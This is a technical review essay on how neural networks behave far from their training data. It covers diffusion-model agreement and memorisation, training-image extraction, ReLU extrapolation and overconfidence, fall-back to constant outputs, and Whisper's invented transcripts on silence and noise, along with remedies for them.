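Adversarial networks and variational autoencoders showed little agreement in the same kind of comparison. Even two perfect variational autoencoders can decode the same code to different images, because their loss doesn't fix the order or signs of the code's coordinates. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the low agreement as a sign that those models had not captured the distribution of the data. The loss of a diffusion model doesn't leave this choice open, because the noise has one value for each pixel and there is only one best denoiser for each noise strength and source of data. A deterministic sampler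 turns that denoiser into a single map from noise to images, so any two networks close to the best denoiser should produce similar images from the same noise.

The loss also explains the contrast with the MNIST experiment. A diffusion model is trained towards a target at every noise strength, but the autoencoders had no target for static, so their output depended on the training seed. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two kinds of network also differ in size, architecture and training data. Zhang and colleagues ran a closer test with inpainting, in which a sampler fills in the missing part of a picture. Convolutional networks still agreed with one another, and so did transformers, but agreement between the two groups fell noticeably. The team suggests that inpainting may give the networks inputs unlike their training data. They also point out that the sampler uses the network's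 derivatives, which ordinary generation doesn't, so the cause remains uncertain.

### New images from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli explain the new images by two limits of convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it, and the network applies the same rule at every position. They worked out the best possible denoiser under those limits. In the notation used above, its output at pixel p is

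Σ_q w_q × (centre pixel of q), with w_q proportional to exp(−|yₚ − q|² / 2σ²),

where yₚ is the patch of the noisy picture around p, and q runs over every patch of the same size in every training image. This is the ideal denoiser again, with patches in place of whole images. Because each pixel has its own set of weights, one part of the picture can move towards one training image while another part moves towards a different one. The result is a mosaic of training patches.

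Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two images, but the local one can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority of its patch. Vertical stripes two pixels wide are allowed because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre, but stripes one pixel wide are not, because only three would. The number of allowed patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

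#### How well the formula fits

The formula and a trained network can start from the same noise, so their outputs can be compared image by image. Kamb and Ganguli made this comparison for two convolutional architectures on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The median r², the share of the variation in a network's output that the formula accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96, though the abstract gives slightly higher values for some datasets. A version of the formula that compares patches only at the same position fitted one network trained on CelebA better, perhaps because eyes and mouths appear in about the same place in every photograph.

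The formula needs no training, but Kamb and Ganguli calibrated its patch size at each noise strength to the trained networks. The patches start large and shrink to less than about 5 pixels across near the end. When patches are that small, distant parts of the picture develop separately, which explains a familiar fault in networks trained on clothing, which sometimes produced trousers with three legs. The formula produced the same faulty trousers when given the same noise.

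Many image generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. For one such network, trained on CIFAR-10, the local formula's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. The ideal denoiser can only return training images, but it still accounts for almost half of the variation, probably because outputs that start from the same noise share broad areas of light and dark. The local formula explains much more, but it leaves out much of what makes the output look like a single object. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on the patch formula and looks for a simpler description in which a few numbers summarise the training data.

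#### What the average and the correlations explain

Separately trained networks may agree partly for a simpler reason, which is that they all approximate a similar basic denoiser. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that, over a wide range of noise strengths, a trained network behaves much like the best denoiser for a Gaussian distribution fitted to the data. That denoiser uses only the average image and the correlations between pixels. At noise level σ, it keeps λ/(λ + σ²) of the input's deviation from the average in a direction where the images have variance λ. When σ = 1, it keeps 90 percent in a direction with variance 9 and about 1 percent in a direction with variance 0.01.

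Two sets of 100,000 faces from the same source have almost the same average and correlations, so two networks that followed this rule would turn the same noise into faces with the same broad layout. The rule can't explain the sharp details, because the denoiser for a Gaussian distribution can only generate Gaussian samples, and the distribution of faces isn't Gaussian.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found further evidence that a preference for local structure matters. They scrambled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same rearrangement for every face, and trained a network on the result. An ideal denoiser would do as well on the scrambled faces as on the originals, since it could undo the rearrangement, but the real network did much worse.

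### How long memorisation takes

Locality cannot be the whole explanation. The main architecture that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used could use the whole picture to compute each output pixel. It memorised its training images when trained on 100 faces but produced new faces when trained on 100,000.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied how this depends on the length of training. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 grey-scale CelebA faces at 32 by 32 pixels and generated 10,000 images at various points in training. They counted an image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

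In a network with 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces in the training set. Memorised images appeared after about 300 steps per face, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping training between these two points gives good images that aren't copies. With fewer than about 330 faces, by the same arithmetic, copying starts before the quality levels off.

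Memorisation came later with more faces even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, so that all networks had processed each face equally often. This rules out the explanation that the delay occurs because a network processes each face less often when there are more of them.

They explain this by the shape of the ideal denoiser. In the example with two training points, at σ = 0.3, the output jumps from about −0.98 to 0.98 as the input moves from −0.2 to 0.2. With thousands of training images, the ideal denoiser has many such jumps at low noise. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, so for a long time during training the network's output stays close to the smooth function that unlimited data would give. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same two stages mathematically for a simplified network whose first layer stays at its random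 starting weights.

Wider networks reached both stages sooner. With enough training images, a network of a given size can't fit the jumps however long it trains. In training on 32,768 faces, the losses on those faces and on new faces were still close after 11 million steps.

The figure of 300 steps per face shouldn't be applied to other models. The main experiments used plain gradient descent with momentum, while most diffusion models train with Adam. In tests on synthetic data, Adam reached both stages in far fewer steps. The largest network had 16 million parameters, compared with 890 million in Stable Diffusion.

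The two explanations are compatible. Bonnaire and colleagues explain why a network can train for a long time without fitting the ideal denoiser, and Kamb and Ganguli describe what a convolutional network computes instead. But the patch formula also depends on the training set, and nobody in these experiments measured how well it matched a network's output as the network went from generating new images to copying training images.

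### Training images recovered from large models

Large models trained on huge datasets can still return some of their training images. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million captioned images. They compared the pictures that different sampling seeds gave for the same caption. These pictures normally differ, so if many seeds give the same one, it is probably memorised.

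"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. It flagged a picture as a likely copy if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical. It recovered over a hundred near copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, including photographs of individual people and company logos. That is a few for every ten thousand captions, and these captions were chosen because they were the most likely to produce copies.

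The rate was higher for small models without captions. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the same project recovered 1,280 different CIFAR-10 images, about 2.6 percent of the training set. The method required several models and a copy of the training set to search. Nasr and colleagues also found that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as adversarial networks.

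Duplication helps explain how a model can memorise a few images out of 160 million. An image that appears k times in the training set has k times the weight in the ideal denoiser, and the network trains on it k times as often. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), but doesn't eliminate it. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered images with far less computation from several newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some of these images copied most but not all of a training image, which makes them harder to detect. These partial copies appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates.

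Models without captions were harder to attack because the user has no text to steer them towards a particular image. The 2025 survey describes a later method that recovered training images from these models too, by training a classifier on a model's own outputs and using it in place of captions.

### What the sampling seed changes

For pictures that a model hasn't memorised, the sampling seed determines the content. To see how gradually the content changes with the noise, Zhang and colleagues chose three noise pictures that led to images of different classes and generated images from a 100 by 100 grid of points on the plane through them. Neighbouring points usually gave similar images. Three different architectures produced similar images from the same noise, and they also divided the plane into regions of similar shape, with changes from one image to another in roughly the same places.

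The sampling seed also affects quality. Kamb and Ganguli examined images from the CIFAR-10 network with attention and found that some starting noises led to recognisable objects, while others led to incoherent pictures that closely resembled the patch mosaic. The network was the same each time, so only the starting noise could account for the difference. A formula with no training seed also produced the three-legged trousers from the same noise, which suggests that some faults come from the noise and the training data rather than from chance in one training run. If so, retraining the network with a new seed might not remove these faults, but changing the sampling seed would.

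#### Starting noise of the wrong strength

A user can also start generation from noise that is too strong or too weak. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by scaling the starting noise to the standard deviation that each model's process required. The two ideal denoisers described above give different predictions for what would happen if the noise were scaled incorrectly.

A deterministic sampler that uses the denoiser for a Gaussian distribution and starts at noise strength σ₀ multiplies the starting picture's deviation from the average image by √(λ/(λ + σ₀²)) in a direction with variance λ. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the deviation, so a starting picture that deviates twice as much as it should produces an image that also deviates twice as much and has too much contrast. Noise that is too weak produces a washed-out image close to the average. If the noise has too much of some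 structure, such as broad shading, the image has too much of it in the same proportion.

With the ideal denoiser for two training points, however, doubling the starting value doesn't change its sign, so the sampler still ends at the same point. A model that had memorised its training set perfectly could therefore be much less sensitive to the strength of the noise than one that produces new images.

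Both predictions assume that the denoiser follows its formula for any input. A trained network might not, because noise of the wrong strength is out of distribution for it. But the networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used respond predictably to scaling, even with noise stronger than any they trained on. They have no additive constants and receive no label for the noise level, so doubling every pixel of the input exactly doubles the output. The sampler also sets its step sizes from the network's output, so doubling the starting picture would give a finished face about twice as bright.

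## What networks output as inputs move away from the training data

Unlike the denoisers that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used, most networks have additive constants, called biases. Far from the training data, the output depends on how large the biases are compared with the network's response to the input. If the response dominates, the output of a ReLU network changes in a straight line as the input moves outwards. If the biases dominate, the output is close to the same value for almost any input. Researchers have found both kinds of behaviour, sometimes in the same network.

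### Straight lines along a ray

A ReLU network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector while the same units stay active. The inputs that activate a given set of units form one of a finite number of convex regions, meaning each region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Multiplying an input by a growing number *t* moves it outwards along a ray from zero. The ray can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so it crosses only finitely many borders. After the last border, each output equals *at* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers.

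The decoders in the MNIST experiment apply tanh at the end, so far out along a ray of codes, pixel i has brightness

tanh(aᵢt + bᵢ).

The brightness approaches 1 if aᵢ is positive and −1 if aᵢ is negative. A pixel with a slope of zero stays at tanh(bᵢ), which may be grey. For example, a pixel with slope 0.5 and constant −1 has brightness 0 at t = 2, 0.76 at t = 4 and 0.995 at t = 8. With a slope of 0.05, it would reach 0.995 only at t = 80. Pixels therefore approach their limits at different rates, and the picture settles into a high-contrast pattern that no longer changes as t grows.

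The slopes depend only on the decoder's weights and the direction of the code. Multiplying a code by t has the same effect as dividing every bias by t and multiplying the final result, before tanh, by t. As t grows, the divided biases approach zero. The slopes are therefore the outputs of a copy of the decoder with no biases and no tanh, given a code of length 1 in the same direction. The slopes for opposite directions are not necessarily negatives of each other, because opposite directions activate different ReLU units.

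This derivation doesn't imply that the pattern will look like a digit. It might look like a 7, for example, if the codes of real 7s extend outwards in that direction, so that the slopes already have the right signs for a 7. How far out a code has to be also depends on the decoder, because the scale of the codes differs between autoencoders.

### Confident classifiers

Hein and colleagues studied classifiers, which use the softmax function to turn a score for each class into probabilities. Far along a ray, every score is a linear function of t, so the gap between the class with the largest slope and the others grows without limit. If two classes have slopes of 1 and 0.9 and no constant terms, the first has a probability of 0.993 at t = 50 and 0.99995 at t = 100. The theorem covers almost every direction if no two classes have identical slopes in any region.

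Real images have limited brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the average confidence (the probability of the top class) on noise images with pixels between 0 and 1. They made half of these from random pixels and half by shuffling the pixels of training images, then smoothed them all and stretched the contrast. In a separate test, they multiplied unsmoothed uniform noise by increasing factors until the confidence reached 99.9 percent.

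| Training set | Confidence on test images | Confidence on smoothed noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 |

The MNIST classifier was far less confident about noise than about digits, but making the noise 1.5 times as bright was typically enough to bring its confidence close to 100 percent. Even after the brightened images were clipped to valid pixel values, confidence stayed above 95 percent for 98.7 percent of them.

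Hein and colleagues reduced confidence on noise by adding noise images to the training set and penalising confident answers to them. Average confidence on new noise fell to 0.100 for MNIST, the lowest possible with ten classes, and digit accuracy hardly changed. The CIFAR-10 classifier also gave 0.100 on ordinary noise, but its confidence rose to 0.985 when the researchers searched near each noise image for the picture that produced the highest confidence. Including such pictures in training lowered this to 0.112. The straight-line theorem still applied, however, and multiplying the input by a larger number restored the high confidence.

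Other designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which adds up bumps centred on the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds an extra class, which receives most of the probability far from the data.

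### How soon the lines begin

Because the number of regions is finite, the output must eventually follow a straight line, but the last border could be very far out. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that it usually isn't far. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation every time. They also proved that, for infinitely wide two-layer networks, the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε.

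The straight line that a ReLU network follows outside its training range is usually wrong. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² learned between −3 and 3. A ReLU network with a slope of 6 at x = 3 predicts about 6x − 9 beyond that point, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units levelled off instead, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many transformers use, behaved like ReLU. A single GELU unit flattens out in one direction, but a network contains units that flatten in opposite directions, and 14 of 15 trained networks grew without limit on both sides.

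A network's predictions outside the training data can be correct if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer network, given enough data, learns a linear function everywhere if the training examples cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when they held one input fixed in the training data or restricted some inputs to one sign.

An autoencoder's target function is linear, since the output should equal the input. But MNIST doesn't meet the condition on directions, because no pixel is negative on a 0-to-1 scale and many pixels near the edge are black in every training image, much like the fixed input in that experiment. So even an autoencoder without a bottleneck isn't guaranteed to copy static correctly.

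### Falling back on a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) proposes that predictions for high-dimensional inputs tend to move towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, it is the average target. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get a probability of 0.1.

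They tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, faces, skin lesions and product reviews. The networks ranged from convolutional image models to a transformer for text. Some were classifiers, some predicted numerical rewards with a squared-error loss, and some predicted a mean and a spread. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish each test set from the training set, with a score of 0.5 if it couldn't and 1 if it always could. As this score rose, the predictions generally moved closer to the best constant. The models that predicted a spread gave larger spreads for less familiar inputs, which rules out the explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

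#### Why the biases take over

A layer multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b before applying its nonlinear function. Kang and colleagues rotated images of digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and found that the size of Wφ in the later layers fell as these changes grew.

Training seems to concentrate both the features and the weights in a small number of shared directions. Features of unfamiliar images point partly outside those directions, so the weights pass on less of them. This reduction accumulates over several layers until the biases largely determine the output. Setting the features at a late layer to zero and running the rest of the network gave an output close to the best constant.

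The theory behind this is narrower than the experiments. For deep, wide ReLU networks trained on two classes, Kang and colleagues show that each layer can respond strongly to only one direction. A feature with little component along that direction at any layer produces a small output, but they don't prove that unfamiliar images have such features. The final bias also matches the best constant only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

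#### Exceptions

Small changes designed to fool an MNIST classifier moved its predictions away from the constant, and the features grew instead of shrinking. An optimiser chose those changes, so they are a poor guide to random noise. The other exception, in networks that estimated age from faces, is more relevant. Kang and colleagues found that blurring the pictures moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it, and the estimated ages rose with the noise. They suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

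Noise can therefore contain a large amount of something the network has learned to detect. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues trained may be another example, because it was more confident about smoothed noise (0.825) than about photographs from three unfamiliar collections (0.738 to 0.764).

#### Using the constant for caution

If a designer chooses the loss so that the best constant output leads to a safe action, a network that falls back on that output will automatically take that action. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict rewards of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Averaged over the ten classes, naming any particular class earns (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours declining, which earns 0.

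The network declined to classify images more often as they became noisier. An ordinary classifier never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data, and it received less reward on unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues don't claim that their approach is the best way to build a cautious system, and the impulse-noise result suggests one way it could fail.

### Large inputs and unfamiliar inputs

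The two kinds of behaviour are compatible because an input's length and its direction have separate effects. Consider a network with a bias c only in its last layer. Its output for an input of length t in direction u is

c + t s(u),

where s(u) is the response to an input of length 1. In an unfamiliar direction, s(u) may be small, which leaves the output near c. But unless s(u) is exactly zero, a long enough input still produces a large response. If s is 1 in a familiar direction and 0.1 in an unfamiliar one, inputs of length 10 produce responses of 10 and 1. An unfamiliar input of length 100 produces a response of 10, as large as the familiar one.

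Uniform static differs from an MNIST digit more in direction than in size. A digit is typically about 9 units from an all-black image, and static is about 16 units away. Their directions differ more because static brightens nearly all the pixels, most of which are dark in a digit. A theorem about how networks behave as inputs move away without limit therefore gives little assurance about static, even if the straight-line behavior it describes often begins close to the data.

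Rocha and colleagues limit unbounded growth to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and associate the move towards a constant with softmax outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs. This division doesn't quite match the evidence. A bounded output can't grow without limit, but it can still be far from the best constant. In the classifiers that Hein and colleagues studied, for example, the softmax output went to near-certainty in one class instead of to the classes' shares of the training data. Kang and colleagues also found shrinking features in networks both with and without normalisation.

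Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so later layers receive values of a fixed overall size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that with one such layer, the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network is bounded for any training set. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. The paper's printed formula for the bound can't be right, because it grows only with the square root of the largest target, and a network that fits its data has to reach the target itself. The same argument still gives a finite bound with the target outside the square root.

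Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of a vector's length but keeps the effect of its direction. As an input moves far out along a ray, a normalised network's output therefore approaches a fixed value for that direction, much as the tanh decoder's output approaches a fixed pattern.

Bounding a network's output, as layer normalisation does, can improve its predictions on inputs unlike the training data. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the predictions explained 50% of the variation with layer normalisation and 31% without it, although the two types of network did about equally well on small proteins. The researchers don't claim that layer normalisation makes extrapolation correct in general.

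Their paper also suggests why high-dimensional networks might return the average. In a very wide ReLU network with many inputs, the neural tangent kernel rates all inputs as almost equally similar, as it does in deep sigmoid networks, provided that the inputs are not too large. Suppose every input has similarity 1 to itself and k to every other input. With n training examples, the formula for the trained network then gives an expected output of

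nk / (1 + (n − 1)k)

times the average target. For k = 0.5 and n = 1,000, that is 99.9 percent of the average. Larger inputs break the assumption, which again separates length from unfamiliarity.

### A digit, an average digit or a generalized character

For an autoencoder with squared-error loss, the best constant output is the average of all the training images. The average MNIST image is a soft grey blob, because the strokes of different digits overlap. If the constant-output account held exactly, static would produce this blob whatever the latent dimension or training seed, since the training data are the same.

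The digits and seed-dependent characters that Agarwala and colleagues found don't fit this prediction. It correctly implies that different noise images can share an output, but it is wrong about what that output is. Kang and colleagues didn't test autoencoders, and a bottleneck gives some reason to expect a different result. If static produced almost no response in the encoder, the encoder's biases would determine the code. The loss doesn't require the decoder to turn that code into the average image. The output could easily be a shape between several digits, and the shape could differ for each seed.

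The straight-line account could also explain the shared character. A noise set affects the network much like one flat grey picture. If the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1, flat greys all lie on the same ray from black, and the brighter sets could be far enough along it to produce the same hardened pattern, while the darker sets might not be. That would fit the two visual groups of outputs, one for darker noise and one for brighter. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, dark and bright greys lie on opposite rays from mid-grey, which could also produce two groups. The grouping is therefore only weak evidence for the account.

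Neither account explains very well why noise produces digits at low latent dimensions. The outputs vary from one noise image to the next, which a single constant can't explain. The straight-line account allows variation, because with two-number codes a small change in direction may be enough to switch from one digit's pattern to another's. But it doesn't explain why the patterns are digits, and it applies only if the codes of noise images lie far from those of the training images.

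Doubling the code of an image of static before decoding it would help distinguish the two explanations. A hardened pattern would stay the same, while a picture that came mainly from the encoder's biases would probably change, since its code need not be far from those of real digits. Checking the contrast would also help, because a character with many intermediate greys can't be a fully hardened pattern.

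Under both explanations, the training seed can still affect the output, because the training data don't determine a function outside their range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes networks trained on the sine function between −π and π. One receives the number x, and another receives the pair (sin x, cos x). Their training losses are indistinguishable, but outside the range only the second keeps receiving familiar inputs, because the pair always lies on the same circle. Changing the seed doesn't change the input format, but it can also lead a network to learn a different function that fits the same data.

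*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes training as a series of corrections to the untrained network, which are weak or ambiguous for inputs unlike the training data. In its experiments with digits, training separated the classes it included, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together. Where the corrections are weak, the output keeps more of the untrained network's random behavior, so it depends on the seed. This can't fully explain the generalized characters, though, because an untrained decoder doesn't produce pen strokes.

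## Speech recognisers given silence or background noise

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, often outputs a fluent sentence when given audio without speech. Researchers call this text a hallucination. It resembles the constant output that Kang and colleagues found models fall back on when given unfamiliar inputs, but a recogniser picks one word at a time, so it produces a clean sentence rather than a blend of many transcripts.

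### How the decoder produces text without speech

Whisper's encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into lists of numbers. Its decoder then gives every possible next word a probability, based on those numbers and on the words already in the transcript. In the simplest setting, the program picks the most probable word and repeats the step. (Whisper works with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

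For a word w, a transcript so far h and audio a, Bayes' rule gives

p(w | h, a) ∝ p(a | h, w) × p(w | h).

The first factor on the right measures how well the audio fits the word, and the second measures how common the word is after h in the training transcripts. Training moves Whisper's probabilities towards the product of the two, though Whisper doesn't compute them separately. Suppose "you" is 30 times as common after "thank" as "goodness" is. If the audio fits "goodness" 1,000 times better, "goodness" is about 33 times as probable as "you". If the audio is a hum that fits both equally well, "you" is 30 times as probable as "goodness".

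Each word Whisper outputs also affects the ones after it. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a speaker who said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this almost correctly, then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter."

Whisper returns an empty transcript if the first token it outputs is the end-of-text marker. It also assigns a probability to a no-speech marker, which its standard software uses to reject segments, with a default threshold of 0.6. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that the decoder that writes the text also supplies this probability, so the check isn't independent.

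*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) attributes the common output "thanks for watching" to training on video transcripts. A general knowledge of English doesn't explain why this phrase is so common. Another frequent output, "subtitles by the amara org community", supports the paper's explanation because it is a written credit that people rarely say aloud. If such credits accompanied closing music or silence in the training data, Whisper learned to output them for that kind of audio. Silence would then not be entirely out of distribution, and the errors would be partly due to the training transcripts.

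Koenecke's team also cites reporting that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. This is weaker evidence because it concerns how OpenAI used Whisper rather than how the company trained it.

### Rates and stock phrases

Barański and colleagues gave the large-v3 version of Whisper 301,317 files without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, after the team had removed anything labelled as speech, singing or music. They added 9,301 files of white noise, pink noise and silence. Whisper output letters or numbers for 40.3 percent of the files. "Thank you" made up 24.8 percent of these transcripts, "thanks for watching" 10.3 percent and "so" 3.8 percent.

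Clip length strongly affected how often Whisper produced text. When the team cut or repeated 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52 percent of the clips at 1 second, 12 percent at 10 seconds and 62 percent at 30 seconds. Changing the length usually changed the words too, so they depended only loosely on the sound, though animal noises often produced words such as "woof".

Published rates for the same model vary widely, partly because researchers count differently. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) counted any output and found a rate of 99.97 percent on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noise. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala applied the no-speech check first and found 76.08 percent on the same set. In Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), large-v3 produced words for 61.9 percent of 42 clips of room noise, but some output, even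 if only a full stop, for all of them.

Wang's team also tested a different type of recogniser, CTC, which labels short slices of audio without using the previous words to choose the next one. Its rate on the city noise was 13.52 percent. This fits the account of the text decoder, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

The encoder's output still contains some of the information the decoder needs to stay silent, though the decoder doesn't use it well. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear boundary in the encoder's activations could separate audio that led to invented text from audio that didn't. Adjusting those activations cut the rate at which large-v3 invented text from 86.88 to 27.33 percent.

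### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

Koenecke's team studied recordings that do contain speech. They used 13,140 segments, each about one sentence long, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the segments through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and again in May 2023, then manually checked the passages that differed. They found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses invented text that was the same both times.

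Whisper produced 312 transcripts with invented text from the 187 segments, and the researchers judged 38 percent of these harmful. Some of the harmful ones described violence, some contained invented names, relationships or illnesses, and some imitated a video presenter or included a web address. In one case, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people".

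The rate of invented text was 1.7 percent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent for the control group. Pauses may explain part of the difference, since 41 percent of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15 percent for the control group. In a statistical model that also included the number of words and the speaker's background, segments with more non-vocal time were more likely to produce invented text. The effect was modest, with an increase from 15 to 41 percent non-vocal audio multiplying the estimated odds by about 1.3.

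When Koenecke and colleagues retested Whisper on the 187 segments in December 2023, it still invented text for only 12. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large drop, because 125 of the 187 had failed in both earlier runs. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable text for these segments, and the team concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the other services might have failed on different ones.

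These errors can mislead readers, who treat a transcript as evidence that a person said certain words and often have no recording to check it against. A digit made from static doesn't mislead people in this way, because anyone who sees the two side by side can tell that they don't match. A recogniser also doesn't provide a reconstruction error. The invented text may follow an accurate transcript of real speech, which makes it more believable. Koenecke (2025) links her summary of the work to an Associated Press report about a transcription tool in hospitals that "invents things no one ever said".

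Odd wording does not reliably show that a speech recogniser has invented text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether invented text could be identified by how improbable a transcript is according to a language model. This measure scored at most 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Remedies and their cost

The table gives results for several ways of reducing invented text in large-v3. The word error rate, measured here on clearly read English audiobooks, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

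| Remedy | Non-speech clips that gave text | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Voice detection before transcription | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.06% → 2.67% |
| Editing the decoder's activations | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| Retraining three attention heads on noise | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Retraining the whole decoder on noise | 99.97% → 0.01% | 2.12% → 100% |
| Retraining on noise, speech and spoken stock phrases | 61.9% → 2.4% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

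The starting rates differ because the studies used different sounds, settings and counting rules, so the final rates can't rank the remedies.

#### Detecting voices and filtering phrases

A voice detector removes the parts of a recording that seem to contain no speech before Whisper receives them. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested one that comes with WhisperX, a modified version of Whisper. It also lowered the error rate on speech from audiobooks, but these are an easy test and don't show how often a detector would remove faint or halting speech. Detectors also let some noise through. Wang's team cites an accuracy of only 61 percent for Silero, a popular detector, on a set of environmental sounds.

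Barański's 2025 study compared Silero with a filter that deletes repeated passages and then any phrase on a list of those Whisper is known to invent. On speech with noise added before or after it, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8 percent, which is possible because added words count as errors. Silero reduced the rate to 8.0 percent, the filter to 17.1 percent, and the two together to 6.5 percent. The filter doesn't remove "thank you", the most frequent invention, because the list leaves out phrases that are common in real speech.

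Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a similar list from a smaller set of sounds, but their list reduced the average rate only from 47.2 to 44.1 percent. Much of the benefit in the earlier test may have come from deleting repetitions, which occurred in about 71 percent of the failures it detected.

#### Changing the decoder

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also compared the decoder's activations for noise clips that produced text with those for clips that didn't. They found the four directions in which the two groups differed most and removed the activations' components along those directions whenever the no-speech probability was at least 0.05. This made the no-speech check reject more noise, but it also rejected 2.86 percent of the audiobook clips.

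*Calm-Whisper* changes the weights instead. Each layer of the decoder has 20 attention heads, which determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. Wang and colleagues switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time, and identified three that together cut the rate of invented text on city noise to 24.10 percent when switched off. They then retrained only those heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. Retraining the whole decoder on the same audio nearly eliminated invented text but destroyed the network's ability to transcribe speech.

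Testing a retrained model only on English audiobooks can miss damage to its performance in other languages. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had retrained for Malay, partly on non-speech audio. The retrained model matched large-v3 on the audiobooks but made far more errors in most of the 58 languages tested.

Zolkepli argues that training on noise alone makes a recogniser output less text of every kind, including transcripts of real speech. To test this, he retrained large-v3 to produce 33 pairs of models. Both models in each pair were trained on noise and ordinary speech, and one was also trained on 22,845 synthetic recordings of stock phrases with correct transcripts. In 32 pairs, the model trained on these recordings was better at transcribing spoken stock phrases.

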